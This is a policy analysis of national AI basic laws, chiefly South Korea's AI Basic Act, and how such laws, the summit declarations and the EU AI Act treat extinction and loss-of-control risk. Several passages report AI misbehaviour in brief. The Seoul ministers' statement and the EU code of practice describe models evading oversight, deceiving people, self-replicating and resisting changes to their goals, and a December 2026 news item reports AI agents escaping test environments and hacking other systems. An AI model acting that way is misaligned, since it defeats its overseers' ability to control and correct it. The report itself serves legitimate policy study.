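# National AI basic laws and how they treat existential risk

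## What a basic law is and what counts as an existential threat

An AI basic law is a statute that sets a country's aims, principles and institutions for artificial intelligence in general terms and leaves most details to later decrees, plans and guidelines. South Korea enacted one in January 2025, and Japan and Taiwan passed theirs later that year. By then, many AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies had publicly warned that advanced AI might cause human extinction.

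None of the three statutes mentions human extinction. Their articles deal with growth, trust and rights, and in places with harm to life and safety. Legislators and officials have discussed people losing control of AI mostly in resolutions, plans and speeches rather than in the statutes themselves. This finding is easy to misread on its own, because legislators write a basic law for others to fill in later. A vague sentence about safety may or may not become a binding rule a few years later.

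### The basic law as a form of legislation

English translators have two names for this kind of statute. The translator of CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English version of South Korea's AI law from a research centre at Georgetown University, followed Korean guidelines in choosing "framework act" and noted that "basic act" would be more literal. The two terms mean the same thing. (Germany's Basic Law is something else entirely: it is a constitution. An East Asian basic law is an ordinary act of parliament.)

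Japan passed its first basic law, on education, in 1947, and South Korea followed in 1966 with one on small businesses. Park (2006), in *기본법의 입법모델연구*, a study for the Korea Legislation Research Institute, counted 43 basic laws in South Korea, almost half of them passed since 2000. Fujikura, Nakayama and Fujikura (2016), in *Formulation Process of Diet Law and Cabinet Law in Japan*, report that Japan had 48 in force at the end of 2015 and that nobody has a firm definition of a basic law. Miyazaki (2017), in *「基本法類」の構造分析*, quotes the nearest thing to an official definition, an answer that a legal officer of Japan's lower house gave in 2003. The officer said that a basic law makes clear the ideas and policies for an important field of government and sets up the machinery to carry them out.

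Basic laws follow a fairly standard order. Park's model begins with the purpose clause, followed by the basic principles, the definitions, an article on how the law relates to other laws, and the duties of the state. A second chapter requires the government to draw up a basic plan, with implementation plans under it, and creates a committee to steer the policy. The remaining provisions cover, in order, the policy measures, a report to parliament, rules on delegating powers, and penalties. Japanese basic laws rarely include penalties. Of the first eight statutes in *我が国の基本法一覧*, a comparison by Japan's land and transport ministry (MLIT), only the disaster law of 1961 has any.

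The steering body is often the most concrete result of a basic law. It usually ranks above an ordinary advisory council, and its job is to coordinate ministries. Miyazaki found that in August 2015 eight of the seventeen special bodies in Japan's Cabinet Office had a basic law as their legal basis.

Japan's AI statute is titled an act "on the promotion of" AI research and use, not a basic law, but Miyazaki's work suggests that it belongs with the basic laws. He gave each Japanese basic law points for the standard elements it contained and took points off for penalties, then scored the "promotion acts" on the same scale. The basic laws averaged about 24 points and the promotion acts about 15, but roughly seven in ten promotion acts scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring basic laws. He concluded that the two usually belong to one family. The plan for the AI bill fits that family closely.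 In *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）*, a briefing for the bureau that vets government bills, Japan's Cabinet Office (2024) described principles and basic measures, a strategy to make them concrete, and a headquarters to promote the strategy.

### What programmatic provisions do

Most articles in a basic law are programmatic provisions, which set an aim for the government but give nobody an enforceable claim. In *基本法と個別法の性格について*, a one-page note for a council on disability reform, Japan's Cabinet Office (2010) says that a basic law provides ideas and direction, while an ordinary "individual" law provides concrete rights and duties and some means of securing them.

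Even a duty on private persons may carry weak sanctions or none. Kitamura (2023), in *訓示規定の法構造*, observes that legislators take some provisions more seriously than others. For the strongest duties, officials can order a violator to comply and prosecutors can bring charges. For others, the only sanction is official advice or publication of the violation, and some duties have no follow-up at all. Japanese lawyers tend to class these weaker duties as "directive" provisions. The same scale works well for an AI law that obliges a company to "endeavour" to do something.

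MLIT's *「基本法」とは*, a short explainer that draws on a legal dictionary, describes a basic law as having the same formal force as any other statute but a superior character towards other laws in its field. Japan's Supreme Court addressed this apparent tension in 1976, in a dispute over school achievement tests that depended partly on the education basic law. According to Park, the court ruled that the basic law could not invalidate a conflicting statute, but that courts and officials should interpret other education laws in line with its wording and aims as far as possible, unless those laws provided otherwise.

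Scholars disagree about what should happen when a later or more specific statute contradicts the basic law. Normally the later or more specific statute prevails. Some of the writers Park reviews would set that rule aside and rank the basic law above other statutes, because its purpose is to keep policy in a field consistent. Others reply that two acts of the same parliament have equal rank, so the later one prevails even if it is unwise policy. A middle group would interpret the two statutes as consistent where the wording allows. Where it does not, they would hold off applying the conflicting provision until parliament resolves the conflict, unless parliament clearly meant to depart from the basic law.

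Park mostly sides with the sceptics. In his view, any superiority a basic law has is only as a guide to interpretation, and an article declaring that it prevails over other laws does not change its legal force. He also observes that open conflicts are rare because basic laws are too abstract to contradict much.

In practice, ministry officials check a new bill against the basic law when they draft it, and a minister who departs from that law has to explain why. HGPI's *What Do Basic Acts Lead To?* (2020), a column from a Japanese health policy institute that was advocating a basic law on dementia, suggests that such acts can create legal as well as political obligations for future lawmaking. Park's account makes that hard to accept. He cites the view that a government that fails to pass the follow-up laws has a political problem, but that it would be difficult to show it had broken the law.

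An exchange in the Japanese parliament in October 2014, which Miyazaki reproduces, is a clear test of the value of a basic law. An opposition member, Sakurauchi, had asked officials what a bill to revive Japan's regions would make possible that was impossible without it. They had answered that it would make nothing new possible, since the headquarters it would create already existed by Cabinet decision. The minister, Ishiba, replied that a later cabinet could drop such a body without asking parliament, whereas a statutory body had parliament's authority behind it and could propose measures that did carry rights and duties. Sakurauchi objected that Cabinet decisions also outlast the cabinets that make them. Ishiba's argument seems the better one for a problem that will last decades, but the benefit is modest, because the law gives an office a longer life and no new powers over anyone outside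 government.

### From principle to rule: environmental assessment in Japan

An environmental impact assessment is a study of the environmental damage a project may cause, done before the authorities decide whether to license it. Japan took twenty-five years to make such studies a general legal duty, and passed a basic law near the end of that period.

*The EIA System in Japan* (Ministry of the Environment, 2012) traces the history of the country's environmental impact assessment (EIA) rules. The Cabinet approved assessments for public works in 1972. A bill for a uniform national system went to parliament in 1981 but lapsed in 1983. In 1984 the Cabinet adopted a standard procedure by its own decision, and officials applied it through administrative guidance, without a statute. The Basic Environment Law followed in 1993, along with a new review of environmental assessment.

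Article 20 of that law, on assessment, only obliged the state to take "necessary steps" to promote assessments. *Major Legislation*, a commentary on the statutes of 1993 in a Waseda University law journal, repeats the widely reported explanation that ministries had fought over jurisdiction, and the Ministry of Construction and others had prevailed over the Environment Agency. The commentary calls the gap in the law highly regrettable. It also notes that the law gave citizens no right to a healthy environment, although members of parliament had raised the idea.

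Four years later parliament passed the Environmental Impact Assessment Act, which took effect in 1999 and set more specific requirements. It covers thirteen types of project and uses size thresholds. Every national expressway needs an assessment, as do airport runways of 2,500 metres or more and thermal power plants of 150,000 kilowatts or more. For projects somewhat below the thresholds, the licensing authority decides case by case. The developer must consult the public and the prefectural governor, and the authorities take the results into account when they issue the licence. The act still leaves some detail to the Cabinet, which can add comparable kinds of project by order, according to the text in Japanese Law Translation's *Environmental Impact Assessment Act* (1997). By March 2012 developers had completed the procedure for 142 projects, and another 24 procedures had ended before completion.

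It is unclear how much the basic law contributed to this, because local governments already had their own assessment rules, the 1984 procedure had given officials practice, and the drafters had foreign systems to copy. Still, Fujikura and colleagues judge that the 1993 law significantly improved Japanese environmental policy, and they trace it to environmental officials working with prominent politicians.

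They compare it with the Basic Law on Biodiversity of 2008, which campaign groups drafted and members of parliament introduced. That law had little influence because the government had already carried out or planned most of what it contained. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that a principle's influence depends less on its wording than on whether some ministry has unfinished work that the principle can help advance.

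### Existential risk, catastrophe and survival

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), a study of what international law requires of states, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk. The definition covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, which here means humanity, and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". An outcome could therefore count even if everyone were still alive, for instance if people were stuck permanently under a tyranny that nobody could overthrow.

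Catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or very large damage that humanity would survive. Many writers do not clearly separate it from existential risk. Ćemalović (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) as an Existential Threat*, notes that people usually apply the word "existential" to the partial destruction of humanity as well as the complete kind. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and they do not distinguish this result from estimates of the odds of extinction. Some people might well survive a nuclear war, so a researcher could agree with the survey statement without predicting extinction.

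Loss of control, by contrast, describes a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, regardless of how much damage results. A company might lose control of a program for an afternoon and face only a large bill, while a group might use an AI system it fully controls to design a plague. A law against loss of control therefore covers one important route to extinction but misses others, and it also covers many less serious accidents.

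Governments use the word "survival" to mean either the continued security or prosperity of one country or the continued existence of humanity. Japan's *Basic Act on Ocean Policy* (2007) contains both ideas in neighbouring articles. One principle describes the marine environment as essential to "the survival of humanity", and the next concerns the safety and security of the seas around Japan. The two aims rarely conflict in ocean policy, but they easily can in AI policy. A minister who calls AI a matter of survival may mean that the country must build it faster than its rivals, while a scientist who uses the same word may mean that everyone should slow down. Unless the context makes clear that the speaker means humankind, it is safer to assume they mean the country.

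The ocean law also shows that parliament can mention the survival of humanity in a basic law.

### Four levels of explicitness

Texts about AI differ in how directly they refer to threats of this kind. Four levels, from the most explicit to the least, are enough to compare them:

1. The text names extinction or human survival, as the ocean law does for the seas.
2. The text names loss of control or catastrophe. An official analysis of California's 2024 bill on advanced AI models, which the governor vetoed, spoke of "catastrophic harms".
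3. The text names harm to life, safety or national security. South Korea's definition of "high-impact AI" belongs here, since it covers systems that may significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights in fields such as drinking water and nuclear facilities.
4. The text names only rights, trust or growth. The purpose clause of the same South Korean law, with its human dignity, quality of life and national competitiveness, is an example.

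The levels measure only a law's wording. The ocean law reaches level 1 because of a sentence that explains why the sea matters, though that sentence doesn't oblige companies to do anything. Japan's assessment law doesn't mention the fate of humanity, but its rules for runways and power stations are binding on developers. The word "safety" in an AI statute stays at level 3 even if a lawyer could argue that it includes preventing extinction.

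The effect of a law's wording also depends on where it appears, as the two South Korean examples from a single statute show. An operative article can give a ministry a duty or a power. A purpose clause cannot do that alone, though according to Park it guides how officials and courts read the rest of the law and limits the discretion of agencies. A supplementary resolution is a request that a parliament or one of its committees adopts along with a bill, and the government may decline it but will suffer some political damage. A basic plan can commit money and set deadlines, but the government can change them in the next edition. A speech binds nobody, although it may be the best evidence of what a minister is thinking. A prime minister's speech warning of extinction may therefore change less than an article that lets a ministry set a safety threshold by decree.

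## How warnings of extinction reached lawmakers, 2022 to 2024

In December 2022, about two years before South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI law, the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as a short part of that year's defence authorisation law. In *Title 6—Domestic Security* of the U.S. Code, existential risk means the possibility that events will end in "human extinction". This definition is narrower than Bostrom's, which also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose their prospects. Congress separately defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to harm or set back civilisation worldwide.

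The wording is at level 1 of the scale, but it doesn't mention AI by name. Congress listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change as examples of the threats, then added "emerging technologies". An earlier version of the bill defined the threats partly by their potential to "lead to human extinction". The final definition refers instead to the destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to civilisation. The change probably made little legal difference, because the definition of existential risk stayed in the bill.

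### What the American act produced

The act required the Secretary of Homeland Security, working with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), to report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that. According to the U.S. Code, each report must contain expert estimates of the combined risk over the next thirty years, separate estimates for the most worrying threats where feasible, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over the next decade. The department also had to write a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. Its planners had to assume that much of the country's infrastructure was down, state and local governments barely functioned, and the armed forces could not help much. FEMA then had to test the strategy in an exercise.

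The American act gave officials no power over anyone who might cause a catastrophe. Its closing clause rules out any new authority for the Secretary except to coordinate the assessments and reports. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-254* describes an earlier plan for an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk, but the final text only requires the two officials to coordinate with senior people from many other agencies. The act therefore lacks the steering body that an East Asian basic law normally creates.

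The department assigned the assessment to a research centre that RAND, a policy research organisation, runs for it. RAND announced the result in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), on 31 October 2024, about ten months after the statutory deadline. There seems to be no public record of the strategy or the exercise. Congress had set no deadline for the strategy, and the one-year limit for the exercise starts only once the strategy exists, so officials could leave both undone without missing a deadline.

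In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) took "emerging technologies" to mean AI and synthetic biology, and gave AI its own chapter. They concluded that AI could worsen the dangers of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and might also result in "human disempowerment". They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and gave no number. They could be much more precise about natural hazards, estimating that a supervolcano erupts about once every 15,000 years and that an asteroid large enough to devastate the globe strikes about once every 10 million years.

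The team had two reasons for not organising the study around probabilities. Evidence is sparse for many of the threats, and AI is entirely new, so there are no past cases to count. The threats also arise in such different ways that a single numerical scale would lose more information than it conveyed. The first reason is hard to dispute, but the second is less helpful to Congress, which must decide how much to spend on each threat and presumably asked for estimates for that purpose.

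The study still contained material legislators could use. Willis and colleagues expected the risk from AI to grow over the next decade, though they could not say how fast or how far. Their list of ways to prevent an AI catastrophe includes pausing development until safety protocols exist. They marked recovery from one as "not applicable", because nobody knows enough about how such a catastrophe would unfold. That is a good argument for acting early, but the statute only requires another report in 2033, and ten years is too long between reports on a risk that is expected to grow in that time.

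### From "extinction" to "severe risks"

Five months after the act passed, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that made extinction a familiar word in AI policy. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war, both of which Congress had also listed. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories.

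Meta's leaders did not sign the warning, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had not signed either.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is only one sentence long because its drafters wanted as many signatures as possible. In the preamble, they wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement should make it easier. Lawmakers could learn from it that people who build AI take the danger seriously, but it gives no probability or date for extinction, doesn't explain how extinction might happen, and proposes no law.

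Governments took up the subject in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The countries included the United States, China, and South Korea and Japan, which would both pass general AI laws within two years. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, though it does not use the word "extinction". It also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that an AI system might pursue something its makers did not want and that they might fail to stop it.

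South Korea and Britain chaired the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which contains neither "extinction" nor "catastrophic". It treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals and refers to a "broad range of risks". The next day, ministers from a larger group issued a more detailed statement, which Australia's industry department published with the leaders' texts as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Neither document lists China among its countries.

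| Text | Who agreed to it | Gravest outcome it names | Wording on control | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act in the U.S. Code, December 2022 | US Congress | "human extinction" | none | 1 |
| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | over 350 individuals | "extinction" | none | 1 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "catastrophic" harm | "unintended issues of control" | 2 |
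| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | none beyond general "risks" | none | 3 |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | "severe risks" | models that "evade human oversight" | 2 |

The table partly reflects governments becoming less willing to give stark warnings. A text that dozens of governments must accept will tend towards words that none of them minds, and several of them were more interested in attracting AI companies than in alarming the public. But the ministers' statement is in one respect the most useful of the five, because it describes specific abilities that a government can test a model for, whereas it cannot test for extinction. The ministers said a model might get around its safeguards, manipulate or deceive people, or copy itself and adapt without human approval. They also named help with chemical or biological weapons as a severe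 risk.

The ministers also said they would work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Legislators need roughly this kind of threshold to turn a warning into a rule. However, neither the ministers' summit nor the one at Bletchley produced a binding duty, and the Bletchley text leaves each country to classify risks by its own circumstances and laws.

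### The EU AI Act as a measuring stick

Meanwhile, the European Union had been writing the AI Act, a very different kind of law. AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) reproduces the Act in full. It has 113 articles, applies directly in every member state, and specifies who must do what and how large the fines are, whereas a basic law would ask a government to promote trustworthy AI. People who find basic laws thin usually have the AI Act in mind as the alternative.

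The act works mostly like product-safety law, with stricter rules for more dangerous uses. Article 5 bans some uses, including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, and inferring the emotions of workers or pupils except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only in narrow circumstances. Companies that break these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

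The next category is "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and those that act as safety components in regulated products. The provider must run a risk-management process, check the training data, keep technical records and logs, and make the system accurate and secure. It must also design the system so that a person can oversee it and, where appropriate, halt it with a stop button or something similar. This is a legal duty to keep a machine under control, but the drafters had hiring tools and medical devices in mind, and a stop button would be of little use against a system that could prevent people from pressing it.

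Threats closer to extinction fall under a separate set of rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and AI agents. The act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable of these models that significantly affects the EU market, either through their reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition would presumably cover human extinction, but it is at level 3 because it mentions safety and security but neither catastrophe nor loss of control.

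The main test for systemic risk is the amount of computation used to train a model. The law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is not that capable. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold and change the threshold itself. South Korea later adopted a threshold ten times as high.

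Training compute is a crude measure of danger, because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. But a developer can estimate it before the model exists and can be tested. The developer of a model in the systemic-risk class must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

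### How a phrase about control became a company's duty

The act's articles say little about what the systemic risks are. Recital 110, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles, is more specific. It calls for attention to risks identified by "international approaches", listing first intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Bletchley signatories had used the same words about control seven months earlier. The recital also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The largest harm it mentions, near its end, is a chain reaction that might affect "up to an entire city".

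Recitals create no duties of their own. Authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles, according to the introduction to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. Park gives a similar role to the purpose clause of a basic law. Recital 110 therefore raises the act's explanatory text to level 2, while the binding definition stays at level 3.

A code of practice followed in July 2025, drafted for the Commission by independent experts with comments from companies and campaigners. Its chapter on safety and security requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The experts listed possible causes, including deception, self-replication,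 the pursuit of power and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

For each of the four risks, a signatory must work out how the harm might happen, test the model for the relevant abilities and tendencies, and compare the results with limits it fixed in advance. If the risk is above the limit, it must add safeguards or hold back the model. It then reports all this to the Commission's AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The company sets the limits itself, which is a serious weakness, but it must write them down and justify them to a regulator.

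The code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign must still obey the act and show their compliance in some other way. Even so, a diplomatic phrase from November 2023 became part of a working compliance procedure in less than two years, because the EU already had a statute with duties and fines to which officials could attach it, and a regulator to fill in the details. Most of the countries that signed at Bletchley had neither a statute of this kind nor such a regulator.

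### Enforcement and delay in December 2026

The EU phased in the act. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates the bans from February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the rest, including the main duties for high-risk systems, was due to follow in August 2026.

The EU amended its AI Act a few weeks before the high-risk duties were due to apply. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), it moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The amendment also strengthened the AI Office and, from 2 December 2026, banned AI tools that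 make sexual images of people without their consent or depict child sexual abuse.

The systemic-risk rules stayed on schedule. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). The omnibus delayed the EU's rules for hiring software, but the EU is enforcing those that cover loss of control, so the delay does not prove that Europe has given up on AI safety.

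The first hard case may come soon. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web (2026) in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, some lawyers argue that the Commission cannot act because the law exempts research.

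The exemption matters a good deal for existential risk. The act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. That makes sense for a product-safety law, because an ordinary product can't harm customers while it is still in the laboratory. But an AI system may escape its developers' control there, before there is any product to regulate. If the lawyers are right, the most detailed AI law in the world would not cover the stage at which a loss of control might begin.

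### A treaty built on principles

In May 2024, the same month as the Seoul summit, the Council of Europe adopted the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*. The Council, which is separate from the EU, is a human-rights organisation of 46 states. Its convention was the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those that signed when it opened for signature that September.

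The treaty is more like a basic law than the EU act is. It sets out seven principles, among them human dignity, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability, and lets each state choose the laws or other measures to implement them. States must provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and must have a procedure for assessing and reducing risks. They can apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or address the risks by other suitable means. States may exempt activities that protect national security, and the treaty does not cover national defence. They report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss issues and make recommendations but cannot fine anyone.

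The convention belongs at level 4 on the scale of explicitness. It addresses threats to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its article titled "Safe innovation" is about testing new systems in controlled settings without harming those values. The wording doesn't suggest that the convention covers extinction, although a lawyer could correctly argue that extinction would violate everyone's right to life.

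One article could still matter for more extreme dangers. It requires each state to consider whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that the state judges incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it does not require the state to adopt either. Japan signed the convention in February 2025, the same month its cabinet sent the AI promotion bill to parliament.

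## South Korea's AI Basic Act, 2020 to early 2026

In May 2024, ministers meeting in Seoul warned of AI models that could evade human oversight. Seven months later, South Korea's parliament passed a general AI law, commonly called the AI Basic Act, that does not mention this danger. Article 32 requires the companies behind the largest models to look for risks and reduce them. The effect of that duty depends on a decree, a ministerial notice that was still a draft in August 2026, and a maximum fine of about $20,000.

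### From 19 bills to one act

South Korean legislators worked on AI legislation for more than four years. The OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates the first bill to July 2020. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* starts with a 2021 bill on fostering AI and creating a foundation of trust, wording that remains in the act's title. That bill ran into trouble before the April 2024 general election. South Korean bills lapse when the Assembly's term ends, so the new members had to start again, and by November 2024 they had introduced about twenty AI bills.

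A subcommittee merged 19 of the bills into a single text. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a note from a Seoul law firm, counts five from the ruling party, twelve from opposition parties and two from sponsors on both sides. The merged text addresses many different interests, with provisions ranging from funding for data centres to rules for software used in hiring. The science committee approved it on 26 November.

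A week later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and the Assembly impeached him on 14 December. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee took up the AI bill on 17 December, and the full Assembly passed it on 26 December. Choi stresses in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that the bill had overwhelming support from both sides despite the turmoil.

The crisis did affect the debate over the bill's exclusion of AI for defence and national security. A presidential decree would define which systems were excluded. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports that Kim Yong-min, an opposition member, thought this could exclude almost anything. Kim asked whether the exclusion might cover tracking lawmakers' locations, as had happened in the recent "insurrection", and suggested treating defence AI as high-impact AI instead. The science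 minister, Yoo Sang-im, replied that the bill should go ahead as a basic law and that parliament could pass a separate defence law if necessary.

Yoo's answer fits the theory of a basic law. But a minister could give the same answer about any omission, and it doesn't oblige anyone to write the later statute. The committee accepted the answer, apparently because almost everyone wanted the bill passed quickly.

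Park Jun-tae, a member of the ruling party, objected to a different provision of the merged bill, one that let the science ministry investigate suspected violations. Park complained that the original bills had not included this power, but it stayed in. Without it, most of the duties on companies would have had no enforcement, so one of the act's most important provisions seems to have been added late and with little discussion.

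The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024), which administers the act, welcomed the vote, saying it established a policy structure, support for industry and a "trust foundation" for high-impact and generative AI. The government promulgated the act on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

By then the Act had already been amended twice, on 1 October 2025 and 20 January 2026, according to the official list of articles from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026). The October change appears to be a by-product of a reorganisation of government ministries. The January change was more substantial. The Assembly passed it on 30 December 2025, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). Some of it applied from 22 January 2026 and the rest from 21 July.

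The January amendment wrote a larger AI council into the act and added three articles, one on the cost of using AI products and two on research institutes. All three promote AI, and none adds a safety duty. The amendment also requires policymakers to consult people who have difficulty using AI. A draft decree of May 2026 defined this group to include job-seekers, farmers, fishers and employees of small companies outside the capital region.

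### What the act requires of the government

The act now has 46 articles, and most of them give work to the government.

| Articles | Subject | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Purpose, definitions, principles, scope, relation to other laws | mainly the government |
| 6–12 | Basic plan, AI council, policy centre, safety institute | the government |
| 13–26 | Research, training data, small firms, clusters, data centres | the government |
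| 27–30 | Ethics principles, voluntary ethics committees, certification | the government, and companies that choose to |
| 31–36 | Transparency, safety, high-impact AI, local representatives | companies |
| 37–43 | Funding, surveys, investigations, penalties | mainly the government |

Only Articles 31 to 34 and Article 36, about 11% of the act's articles, place firm duties on companies. Lee (2026), in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, a review for the Stimson Center, reports that lawmakers like to describe the act as 80 to 90% promotion. Only 17 articles, or 37%, are strictly promotional, so the lawmakers must be counting nearly every article that doesn't restrict anyone.

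The opening articles contain the usual principles. Under Article 3, AI should develop in ways that make it safer and more reliable and improve people's lives, and people affected by an AI system should be able to get a meaningful explanation of its results where feasible. The explanation principle is programmatic, but Article 34 attaches a rule to it by requiring companies that offer high-impact AI to have a plan for giving such explanations. The rule corresponding to Article 3's general safety principle matches it much less closely.

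Article 4 extends the act to conduct abroad that affects the South Korean market or users in South Korea. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this reach may be wider than the EU's, since it does not seem to require anyone to put a product on the Korean market. The same article narrows the act by excluding defence, which removes some of the systems whose failure could kill large numbers of people. As an alternative, the minister promised only the possibility of another law.

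Articles 6 to 12 follow the standard pattern of a basic law. The science minister draws up a basic plan every three years, and a council under the president approves it. When the council recommends a change to a law or system, the responsible ministry must prepare a plan to carry it out. The act also provides for an AI Safety Institute and an AI policy centre. By Lee's account, nobody had yet set up the policy centre in July 2026.

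The council had been running since September 2024 and the institute since November 2024, so the act created neither. Japan had a very similar argument over regional revival in 2014, when the minister defended putting an existing office into statute. The case for doing so is fairly strong in South Korea, because the president who launched both bodies lost office within months, and his successor's government kept the council, renamed it and enlarged it.

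*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, supports a council that sets strategy and directs money, but objects to its influence over regulation. ITIF argues that the health ministry understands medical AI better, and the transport ministry self-driving cars, than any central body could. This argument is reasonable for hospitals and cars, but less convincing for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon or that might escape its developers' control, because no single ministry is responsible for either danger.

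The safety institute's job is to analyse risks, develop ways to evaluate safety and cooperate with other countries. The OECD describes the institute's purpose as protecting citizens' lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI. This mandate is the closest the act comes to giving a public body responsibility for extreme risks. But ITIF wants parliament to authorise the institute to test systems already in use and to publish the findings, which suggests that its present mandate does not clearly allow this.

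The 17 articles on promotion direct officials to support research, set standards, provide training data, attract specialists, help start-ups and favour small firms. They also allow officials to designate AI clusters and help fund data centres. The government's AI budget rose from 3.3 trillion won in 2025 to 10.1 trillion won (very roughly $7 billion) for 2026, according to ITIF.

### Transparency and high-impact AI

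Articles 27 to 30 deal with ethics principles, voluntary ethics committees inside companies and voluntary certification. The binding rules start at Article 31.

A company that offers a product based on generative or high-impact AI must tell users so in advance. If the product generates text, images or other content, the company must label the output as AI-generated. For ordinary output it can use a hidden, machine-readable watermark, but realistic fakes need a label that people will notice. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) notes exceptions when the use of AI is obvious or a company uses it only internally. Artists can place the label where it won't spoil the work.

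Only systems used in certain areas count as high-impact AI. CSET's translation of the definition lists ten areas, including energy supply, medical devices, transport, police use of biometric data, student assessment, and decisions on loans and jobs. The government can add others by decree.

Before offering a product, a company must check whether the product is high-impact, and may ask the ministry to confirm its conclusion. For high-impact products, Article 34 requires a risk-management plan, a plan for explaining results, measures to protect users, and human supervision. The company must keep records of these measures for five years and publish the main points, along with the name of the person responsible for supervision. An assessment of the product's effect on basic rights is optional, but government buyers must give priority to products that have had one.

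A foreign company needs a representative in South Korea if it has 1 trillion won in annual revenue, 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of more than a million daily users in the country. In *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US International Trade Administration advises American companies to check compliance before launching a product there.

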